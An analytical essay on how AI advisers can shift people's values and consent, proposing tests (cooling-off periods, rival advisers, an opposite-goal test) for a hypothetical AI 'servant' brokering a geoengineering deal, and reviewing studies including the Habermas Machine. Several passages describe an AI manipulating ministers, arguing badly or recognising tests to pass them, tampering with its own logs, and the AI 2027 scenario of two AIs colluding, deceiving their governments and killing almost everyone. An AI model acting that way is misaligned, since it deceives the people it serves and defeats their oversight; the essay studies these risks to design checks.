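*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Hong Kong on how easily a conversation can change what somebody thinks is wrong. The 53 participants, who were about 23 on average, each read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, or a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend. For each scenario, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it answered in text, and then rated the act again.

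In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot had secret instructions to shift the person's judgement of that scenario. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and it chose at random if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

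| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts towards strictness were more than a point, and those towards leniency about half a point. Neither had faded after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Participants' views on how much punishment each act deserved changed less consistently.

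A weakness in the design could have inflated these effects. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, the way they would have drifted anyway. The unrelated chats are a poor check on this because their average mixes high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. The design would have been more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some high ratings higher and some low ones lower.

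They also infer from two ratings that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and as convincing as the neutral one. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it, so asking participants directly whether they had noticed would have given better evidence.

These results are weak evidence of a change in moral values. The participants revised their judgement of particular acts, and may have done so because the chatbot mentioned a circumstance they hadn't considered. Two weeks is also a short time, since most of the opinion change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured disappeared over ten months. Still, the servant would have months to work on B, whereas the chatbot had 20 minutes spread over four topics.

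### When people ask to be told what to value

In ordinary use, people often invite the influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often an AI assistant might leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. The January study, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

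Sharma and colleagues give an example of a distorted value judgement that is close to B's case. A person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest has the facts right, including the forest's ecological importance. In conversation with an assistant, the person comes under unconscious pressure to believe that economic needs should override protecting nature. Sharma and colleagues count pressure toward the opposite view as equally distorting. They take values to be deep guiding principles that each person has to discover for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement can do harm even when it is trying to help.

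A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's own values are, so the researchers mostly measured potential. A conversation has potential for value distortion when the user hands moral judgements over to the AI. Another Claude model sorted the conversations into four levels:

- **None.** The AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild.** Users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say.
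- **Moderate.** Users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong.
- **Severe.** Users systematically hand over their moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

According to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, the severe level occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the moderate level in about 1 in 210 and the mild level in about 1 in 70. Distorted beliefs, values and actions were all much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% showed moderate or severe potential for such distortion, than in those about software, where fewer than 1% did. Users in the value cases typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?", received a verdict on a partner or relative, and accepted it, rarely pushing back.

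The study found no case in the main sample where value distortion had demonstrably happened. This is only weakly reassuring, because the method could detect distortion only if the user reported it in the same conversation, and people who don't notice their values shifting can't report it.

Users' ratings also suggest that asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change catches the changes they already regret but misses the ones that took hold. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where there were signs that distorted values or actions had actually resulted, but this is hardly surprising, because those signs often consisted of the user expressing regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs mostly showed no regret,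 and they still gave above-average ratings.

The study cannot establish what caused any of this, and it covers only one company's product. But its four levels would help us interpret the servant's sessions with B. If a minister asks, "How much should we care about a drought?" and the servant answers "about 1", it has taken over a decision that belongs to B, even though B asked and the servant hid nothing. If the servant instead describes what droughts have meant to different people in B and then asks the minister the same question, the decision stays with B.

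### Changes that nobody notices and nobody intends

Suppose the servant never tried to change B. Both governments asked it to report every option in billions of dollars a year, and it did so honestly for two years. Harvests have a dollar value, but the place of the monsoon in village life does not, so B's ministers gradually stopped bringing it up. Their estimate of what a drought would cost fell from 10 to 1 without any of them noticing. Is the new estimate B's own?

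Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that acting on one's own values isn't enough for autonomy if those values came from a process that alienates the person from who they are. Philosophers disagree about which processes do that, but Buijsman and colleagues propose as a minimum condition that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits their most central commitments.

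Two experiments suggest that people can pick up an AI system's leanings without realising it. In Vicente and Matute (2023), people who classified medical images with a biased AI assistant went on making its mistakes after it was gone. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. The writers' own opinions moved towards the model's, and only 10% of those who already agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that it was biased. Both experiments measured judgements or opinions shortly afterwards, so it is still a conjecture that such shifts build up into a change of values over years.

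*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) responds to two objections from a commentary by Aboodi (2025). The first is that unnoticed shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but are not a separate problem. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

Aboodi's first objection is persuasive about blame. People's values drift all the time as they age, move or change jobs, mostly without their noticing, and we don't think anyone has wronged them. If the servant reported in dollars because B asked it to, it is hard to blame the servant. But an investigator also has to decide whether B's consent should stand, and that does not depend on whether anyone is to blame. B agreed to risk its monsoon after losing sight of a reason it had cared about. Buijsman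 and colleagues are right that this matters to B however it happened. They also note that changed values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills, because people's new values get in the way when they try to recover the old ones.

The awareness condition is easy to meet, though. B could in principle notice the change by comparing its answers with the record from March, so the shift might pass even if nobody had made the comparison. A stricter rule would require the servant, or preferably B's own recorder, to show B the comparison before B consents. Even that may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias.

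The cultural objection has less force here. Buijsman and colleagues warned that unnoticed shifts are a particular danger for people outside WEIRD cultures, because language models tend to reflect American values. A government that prizes harmony with its neighbours over getting its own way could complain, in its own terms, that two years of reports had taught it to weigh costs and benefits as an American would. It might also see A's strong wish for the project as a good reason to give way, and an investigator should accept that reason if B held it in March. But whatever their cultures say about individual autonomy, A and B agreed to a veto rule, which makes no sense unless each government's own judgement counts.

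## Testing an agreement after it is reached

The checks so far concern how the servant won B's consent. An investigator can also test the consent itself by changing B's circumstances and seeing whether B still agrees. This test doesn't require knowing what the servant intended.

Suppose B signs in September, but under the agreement its consent doesn't bind until March.

### Six months without the servant

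During those six months, B's ministers have no contact with the servant, and nobody starts work on the project. In March the ministers vote again by secret ballot. The agreement fails if they withdraw their consent or if, say, they raise the cost they assign to a drought from 1 back to 8 without learning anything new about droughts.

Some laws already let people change their minds after making an agreement. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives people 14 days to withdraw from most purchases they make online or on the doorstep. The US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act is a closer model. It gives employees who are asked to sign away the right to sue for age discrimination, often in return for severance pay, at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to revoke the agreement. The employer must also advise them in writing to consult a lawyer. Under both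 laws, the agreement stands unless the person acts to end it. A minister who is only mildly uneasy may never do so, so B's consent should lapse unless the ministers renew it.

A two-week wait would probably be too short, since the five-minute chats in the Hong Kong experiment still affected people's moral judgements two weeks later. But a longer wait delays the benefits of a good deal. If the cooling project would bring the two governments a net 6 a year, they would lose 3 by waiting six months.

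A capable servant can prepare for its absence. Before it falls silent, it could encourage the ministers to defend the project in public, so that backing out would embarrass them. It could get B to sign in spring, so that the wait covers a hot summer. It could also win over officials and journalists who will keep talking to the ministers afterwards.

### Explaining the deal unaided

While the servant is away, each minister separately explains the agreement to the investigator, without notes or help from any AI. The minister has to say what B gives up, what it gets, why it dropped its objection and what would make it object again. Then the minister makes the best case against the agreement, and someone who still opposes it judges whether that case is fair.

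It is a bad sign if a minister has six reasons for the project and only a feeble one against it, or if several ministers repeat the same phrases from the servant's briefings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a related check on whether people still understand the AI research that AI systems do.

This test can fail a good agreement, because ministers sensibly rely on experts for things they can't explain themselves. It can also pass a bad one, because a servant that expects the test can teach the ministers the strongest objections and an answer to each. The investigator should therefore raise some objections that never came up in the servant's sessions and see how the ministers respond.

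The ministers should also record their own view before they hear from any AI adviser, even a loyal one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and machine judgement. In the usual one, an AI recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnoses and misinformation, because people weren't good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect.

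### An adviser for each commander

Each government then brings in its own AI adviser. The adviser should come from a different developer and be rewarded for finding flaws in the deal, judged by that government's original aims. B's adviser gets the transcripts, the record of B's aims and the servant's evidence. The agreement fails the test if the adviser finds a missing fact or a better deal that changes the ministers' votes.

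*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), which followed the same economists' *Bayesian Persuasion*, explains why a rival adviser can help. It starts from the fact that an adviser can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. In the monsoon example, B thought the monsoon had a 30% chance of surviving the project and would consent at 50%. A misleading "go" raised B's estimate to exactly 50% and won its consent 60% of the time.

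If B also has an adviser that wants it to refuse, that adviser gains by publishing the full forecast whenever the servant says "go", because half of those consents then become refusals. If the adviser's own reports left B at 40%, the servant would gain by revealing more. Any remaining doubt helps one of them and gives the other a reason to remove it. The only stable outcome is therefore that B learns the truth, which raises B's average result from 0 to 0.3.

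Rivalry does not always work this well. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that its effect is ambiguous in general and depends on what information each adviser can supply. Their result applies to the monsoon case only if each adviser can produce any further evidence independently. If only the servant can run the climate model, B's adviser may suspect a slanted forecast and be unable to offer a better one.

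The advisers also have to want different things. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, show that two advisers with identical aims are hardly better than one. Even a small chance that their aims differ can help, if the listener uses it. In one of their examples, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two experts probably wants it to go ahead regardless, but has a 10% chance of sharing the policymaker's aims. A policymaker who listens to both may still be right only 59.5% of the time. One who first compares the experts' reporting rules, and then hears only the more informative expert, is always right, because the experts compete to be chosen. However, the experts must commit to their rules in advance, and a government may find it hard to hold a superintelligence to such a commitment.

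Advisers who disagree can still all miss the same thing. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that several competing, flawed AIs can serve a user about as well as a perfectly loyal one would, if the user's interests are roughly a blend of the AIs' interests. If one adviser cares only about harvests and another only about cost, no blend of their interests will include what the monsoon means to village life.

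### Do opposed advisers improve people's judgement?

Wu and Ye (2021) tested the economic theory in a laboratory, in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, and found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one did. Two more recent experiments used AI advisers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half of whom doubted the scientific consensus, judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In both experiments, people gave an answer, heard from one AI arguing for one side or from two AIs arguing for opposite sides, and answered again.

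| Experiment | Correct answers, one adviser | Correct answers, two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Both gains from opposed advisers were statistically significant, but neither was large. In the second experiment, the people with two advisers started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a drift towards guessing. In both experiments, the lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a real adviser might do so less often.

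The results for the lone adviser are the more worrying ones for B, which has spent a summer in private sessions. When the single AI in the study by Rahman and colleagues disagreed with someone's first answer, it talked them out of a wrong answer in 62 of 83 sessions and out of a right answer in 71 of 140, so more of the changed answers ended up wrong than right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which many of the errors people made with a lone adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

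The ministers should vote separately after hearing both sides. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise it further. When AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

B might prefer to have a weaker AI that it trusts do the judging, but in tests this mostly didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A more promising approach is to make the advisers narrow their dispute to a single point that B can check, such as one rainfall measurement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of weak judges by 12.9% on average.

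None of this shows that B could referee between superintelligences. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a comparison of several oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the system under scrutiny became stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

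A servant could also use an opponent to its advantage. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI agent objected to a persuader's recommendations. As the title indicates, people tend to follow when they see the objector persuaded, so B should be wary of an adviser that objects for a week and then gives in.

### Advisers with a shared interest

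The peace settlement in AI 2027, called "The Deal", would pass several of these tests. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine that by 2029 the United States and China rely on superintelligences built by rival companies, and that each AI secretly has its own aims. The Chinese AI recognises what the American one is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

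Once both countries have armed themselves, the AIs propose replacing themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and international monitors watch the replacement. But Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of the AIs that designed it. It behaves well for months while public trust grows, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

A six-month delay would have revealed nothing, because Consensus-1 was willing to wait longer than that. Each country had its own adviser, and the two advisers had different goals, but they failed as a check on each other because both wanted to keep their goals hidden. Rivals expose information only on questions where they want different answers. American and Chinese AIs might expose every weakness in each other's proposals on trade or missiles, but neither would mention that both were deceiving their commanders.

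The scenario is fiction, and it assumes that developers have failed to control either system. AI 2027 suggests that a jointly designed successor could be a good way to enforce a treaty if developers did control both systems. In the dispute over the sky, the servant and the advisers could share a much more ordinary interest. If they all earn points when a deal goes through, none of them has a reason to find fault with it.

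An investigator can test whether advisers are covering up flaws by planting some. The governments give the advisers a practice agreement with, say, 20 bad clauses, and count how many each adviser reports. An adviser that misses most of them is either incompetent or covering up, and B should replace it either way. But a capable adviser might recognise the exercise, report all 20 and stay silent about flaws in the real agreement.

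Breaking up the alliance may not produce a clear answer either. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US president orders two rival AIs to investigate each other. One is honest and becomes increasingly sure that the other is dangerous. The dangerous one has already tampered with its own logs, and it points to whatever looks most suspicious in its rival's behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous.

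### Having the servant argue the other side

The opposite-goal test measures how much an agreement depends on which side the servant was arguing for. The investigator recruits people who resemble B's ministers, such as retired ministers and senior officials, and randomly splits them into two groups. The servant tries to win consent from one group and refusal from the other, with the same evidence, time and reward for success.

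The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers and 100 people in each group:

| Consent when the servant argues for the project | Consent when it argues against | Consenters in the first group who followed the servant |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | at least 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 90 | 45 | at least 45 of 90 (50%) |
| 90 | 10 | at least 80 of 90 (89%) |

Because the groups are random, the second group shows roughly how the first would have voted if it had heard the opposite case. In the last row, about 10 people in 100 consent when the servant argues against the project. So at most 10 of the first group's 90 consenters would have consented either way, and the other 80 or more consented because the servant argued for the project.

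That row is a failure because the project can't be both right and wrong for B, so the servant has won 90% of a group over to the wrong answer. B's consent is then very weak evidence that the project is good for it, since the consent mostly reflects which answer the servant was trying to get. In the first row, the servant's choice of side hardly matters, and the evidence may have persuaded people by itself.

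Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

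The test was more informative when the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Under that rule, arguing for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against them lowered it by 11.0, and the gap now gave some indication of which side was true. The servant should therefore take the opposite-goal test under the same rule, with someone checking its claims. Even then, the AI could mislead people to some extent by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

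The recruits need protection too, since half of them will hear the servant argue for the wrong answer. Costello and colleagues followed the conversations that promoted false claims with a second one that corrected them. In the first study, this left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. B's ministers might benefit from a similar session during their six months.

The easiest way for a servant to pass the test is to argue badly. If it wants B's consent to stand, it can make a weak case for refusal, so that 80 people in the second group still consent and the project looks obviously good. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) describes in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. To guard against this, a rival system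 should also argue for refusal. If neither system can persuade many people to refuse, the result is more convincing.

A servant might also argue badly without meaning to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured before the debate. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect the servant's own leanings rather than the project's merits.

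Failing the test doesn't prove manipulation, because on a close question an honest and skilful advocate might win over most of either group with good arguments. The recruits also can't fully stand in for B's ministers, who have had months of private sessions. But the investigator can't test the ministers without giving the servant another chance to influence them.

### A right to reopen

Some faults appear only after the project has begun. The agreement should therefore let either government demand a review if sealed records show that the servant misled it, or if results depart from the forecast, for instance if B's monsoon rainfall drops by more than a stated amount. The investigator then opens the records, and B decides again. The agreement fails if B would refuse it given the new evidence.

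Existing treaty law would not help B much. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can challenge its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. If the servant misled B without A's knowledge, that provision may not apply. A state also loses the right to object if it learns the facts and then acts as if the treaty were valid. The governments would need to write broader terms of their own.

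A could fairly object if those terms were too broad. Once A has spent billions on the project, B could threaten to reopen the deal just to get a higher payment. Requiring new evidence or a failed forecast, rather than regret alone, would limit such threats.

A servant that has thoroughly changed what B wants can leave B's right to reopen the agreement in place, because B will never want to use it. The agreement should therefore also set fixed dates for review, and let somebody other than B's ministers, such as a court or the opposition in B's parliament, call for one. The servant could also make the project hard to stop. Particles in the upper atmosphere mask warming without removing its cause, so ending a large project suddenly could bring rapid warming. B's right to reopen the agreement would be worth little after ten years unless the plan included a safe way to wind the project down.

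### When a test fails

A failed test should suspend the agreement rather than cancel it. Suppose each of the four tests before March wrongly fails a good agreement 10% of the time, independently of the others. If one failure were enough to cancel an agreement, the governments would lose about 34% of their good agreements (1 − 0.9⁴).

The servant shouldn't get to keep revising a deal until it passes. If an engineered agreement has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers should also keep the test results out of the servant's training, because training on them would teach it to pass the tests.

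The governments should instead go back to the record of B's original aims and look for a trade, such as the payment of 7. If that fails, B can pass the decision to ministers or officials who have never dealt with the servant. If they refuse as well, the servant should leave the sky alone.

In this deadlock the two governments together lose the project's net gain of 6 a year, so an engineered agreement is better if only the total counts. But the veto exists to stop A from gaining at B's expense without B's consent, however large the total. A can still try to win that consent by paying B more than 4. If B refuses at any price, the project doesn't go ahead, and people die whom cooler summers would have saved.

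Deadlock also favours whoever prefers things as they are. If A had already begun the project and B wanted to stop it, a rule that the servant changes nothing without unanimous consent would protect A while B's fields dried out. In a stand-off like the one before The Deal, deadlock could end in war. The commanders should therefore agree, before the talks begin, on what will happen if the talks fail. They might choose a small trial that either side can end, or a freeze on new weapons that human inspectors can verify.

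An investigator also shouldn't assume that the servant played no part in a deadlock. In another lecture that Gibbs describes, Christiano warned that an AI trying to undermine human control could "play off humans with conflicting goals". Commanders who distrust each other are less likely to act together against their servant. If B would have accepted 7 before the talks but refuses any price after a summer of private sessions, the investigator should test its refusal in the same way as its consent.

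## The checks applied to a real system, the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is probably the best-studied AI system built to find agreement. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say believed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They collected the data in 2023 using Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results show what a system far weaker than today's could do.

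The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Around five participants each write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the group several statements.
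5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks one. Each participant then writes a private critique of it.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

The smaller model learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and the probability that the person prefers statement i to statement j is:

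e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The Schulze method then compares the statements in pairs, counting how many people prefer each, and near-identical statements don't split the vote.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by putting 439 people into 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, and the AI wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), though participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant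 difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Participants rated a position such as "taxes are too high" before and after the session, and "group agreement" was the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. A group split 80% to 20% scores 60. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, the average score rose by about 8 points. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

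To measure how much the statements reflected minority views, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had 29% of the influence on the original statements and 36% on those revised after they wrote critiques. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

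Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population took part in an online citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
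| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is much stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three issues. Views on Brexit didn't change. On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority position, so a vote after the session could have had the opposite result from a vote before it.

### What the system is rewarded for

The training did not directly reward the system for changing anyone's position. One model learned to write statements like those that earlier participants had rated highly, and the other learned to predict rankings. Michael Henry Tessler said the language model was "not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). The system also picks each statement for the immediate endorsement it is expected to get, which doesn't favour statements that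 change people's views in one round to win their endorsement in the next. This removes most of the incentive to influence people that a servant would have over months of talks.

A smaller incentive to change people's views may remain. If a statement wins people over as they read it, they will rank it highly, and the model that predicts rankings will learn to favour similar statements. Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected what the rest of the group had thought at the start. They take this as a sign that a good statement lets people shift their perspective. It could equally mean that choosing statements for endorsement also selects those that change people's positions. Researchers could test this by showing some groups the winning statement and others a discarded one, then comparing how much each group's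 positions changed.

It is also uncertain how much the selection step contributes. The developers found that the simulated election raised endorsement the most. But when *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the system around a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, adding more candidate statements did not clearly improve the results. On a measure where lower is better, the rebuilt system scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. A simpler selection method did better throughout. The rebuilt version lacked the original's specially trained models, which may explain the difference.

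The voting rule would be little help to two governments. If only A and B vote, the Schulze method eliminates the statements that both rank below the same alternative, and the remaining statements tie. "A pays 5" ties with "A pays 9" because A prefers the first and B prefers the second, so whoever designs the tie-break decides how to divide the gain.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that minorities influenced the Habermas Machine's statements only on average, which guarantees nothing to a particular minority. It proposes a stronger rule, under which a group's power to block a statement would grow with its size. For example, 30% of the participants could block a statement if they all preferred more than 70% of the possible statements to it. A and B are each half of the voters, so each could block an option if it preferred more than half of the options to that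 one. If the options were payments of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, only 7, the even split, would survive. But if the servant had offered only 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, the survivor would be 5, so even a fair voting rule doesn't protect B from a servant that chooses the options.

### What participants could learn and check

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts or add evidence. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement. Their citizens' assembly also left out the expert testimony such assemblies normally hear. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 discussion by the developers, says the design deliberately set aside the quality of information. So better forecasts can't explain why people changed their positions, although participants may have learned from each other's arguments.

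Everyone in a group read the same statements, which rules out the trick of telling three governments three different true things about where the rain will go. But participants in the main experiments never saw one another's opinions, so they couldn't tell whether a statement represented the group fairly. They also couldn't see the system's predictions of how they would vote. The developers now suggest showing people these predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

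An investigator with full access could do much better. The system discards 15 of every 16 candidates, so a complete log would contain the statements the group never saw and the predicted votes used to eliminate them. But all 16 might lean the same way. The developers say the original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates varied.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. Similar wording doesn't prove that a contribution influenced a clause, so the system would also rewrite the clause without that contribution and check whether it changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times a round. Zaghouani has not tested this design. If it worked, B could ask why a draft treaty mentioned drought only once, and find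 out whether its own submission had made any difference.

### Why people's positions moved

Participants must have changed their beliefs, values or the way they answered the question. Trade can't explain the movement because nobody offered anybody anything, and a new option can't explain it because participants rated the same position before and after.

Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in more than a quarter of rounds, people said both that their view hadn't changed and that the group statement expressed it better than their own text had. The AI may have expressed their view better than they could in five minutes. Their views may also have shifted without their noticing.

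The most informative comparison is with 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. On average, their groups didn't become less divided. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments didn't exchange arguments with each other, so such an exchange couldn't have changed their positions. He attributes the change to the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement based on its predictions of what people would accept.

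That goes further than the evidence. Participants usually gave reasons for their opinions, and the statements could include those reasons. Groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from this form of mediation rather than from anything specific to the AI. But Palomo Hernández is right that something other than exposure to people's arguments seems to have mattered. A well-written summary may make the arguments easier to understand. People may also learn from it what their group thinks, and conform. The comparison with unmediated groups can't separate these explanations. Another weakness is that those groups had no critique round, so they had less time to reconsider.

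An experiment could test for conformity. Some participants would read a statement with its reasons but be told that it came from strangers, while others would learn only that their group had agreed. If those who saw no reasons moved just as far, that would point to conformity. Participants should also have to defend their new positions. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which studies how chatbots influence people's views on policy, asked participants whether the conversation had changed their minds and had them explain in their own words. Tessler and colleagues asked whether and how people's views had changed, but the published results don't show whether people had reasons they would stand by.

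Tessler and colleagues checked whether political bias in the AI had caused the shifts in the citizens' assembly. This matters because four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left. They found no significant link between how many of a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved to it. This is useful evidence against crude slanting, but the test reduces each statement to a point on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". When the researchers applied the same measure to participants' own opinions, it accounted for only 41% of the variation in their ratings. A statement at the exact midpoint could still persuade people through its choice of reasons.

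*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the Habermas Machine result "underdetermined" because the experiments don't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the AI found wording that enough of them could accept. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a different system, which helps people reflect before a group discussion, and acknowledges that either reflection or steering could change their opinions. Opinions moved by an average of 0.73 with the AI and by 0.76 and 0.79 in the two comparison groups. The paper takes this as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer people. The result is mildly reassuring, but opinions can move by the same amount whether the reasons are good or bad.

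It is also unclear whether the changes lasted. In the 2024 study, participants last rated their positions right after the session, and none of the seven experiments the paper lists was a later follow-up. The citizens' assembly met for three weeks but discussed new questions each time. No one ran the equivalent of the opposite-goal test either.

### Whether agreement should be the goal

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has concerns about building a "generator of consensus", including what kind of agreement it produces, whose moral views it includes, and how it affects people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani summarises the argument as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and letting people work out their views together.

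Palomo Hernández makes a more detailed case that the design contains political choices. An AI generated the discussion questions from examples the developers had written, and the developers removed questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants worked alone and could only write opinions and judge statements. Above all, the procedure always ended with a group statement, so a group couldn't conclude that its members had irreconcilable views. He argues that this misreads Habermas, who thought that people should be open to agreement but may fail to reach it, and that any result should remain open to challenge.

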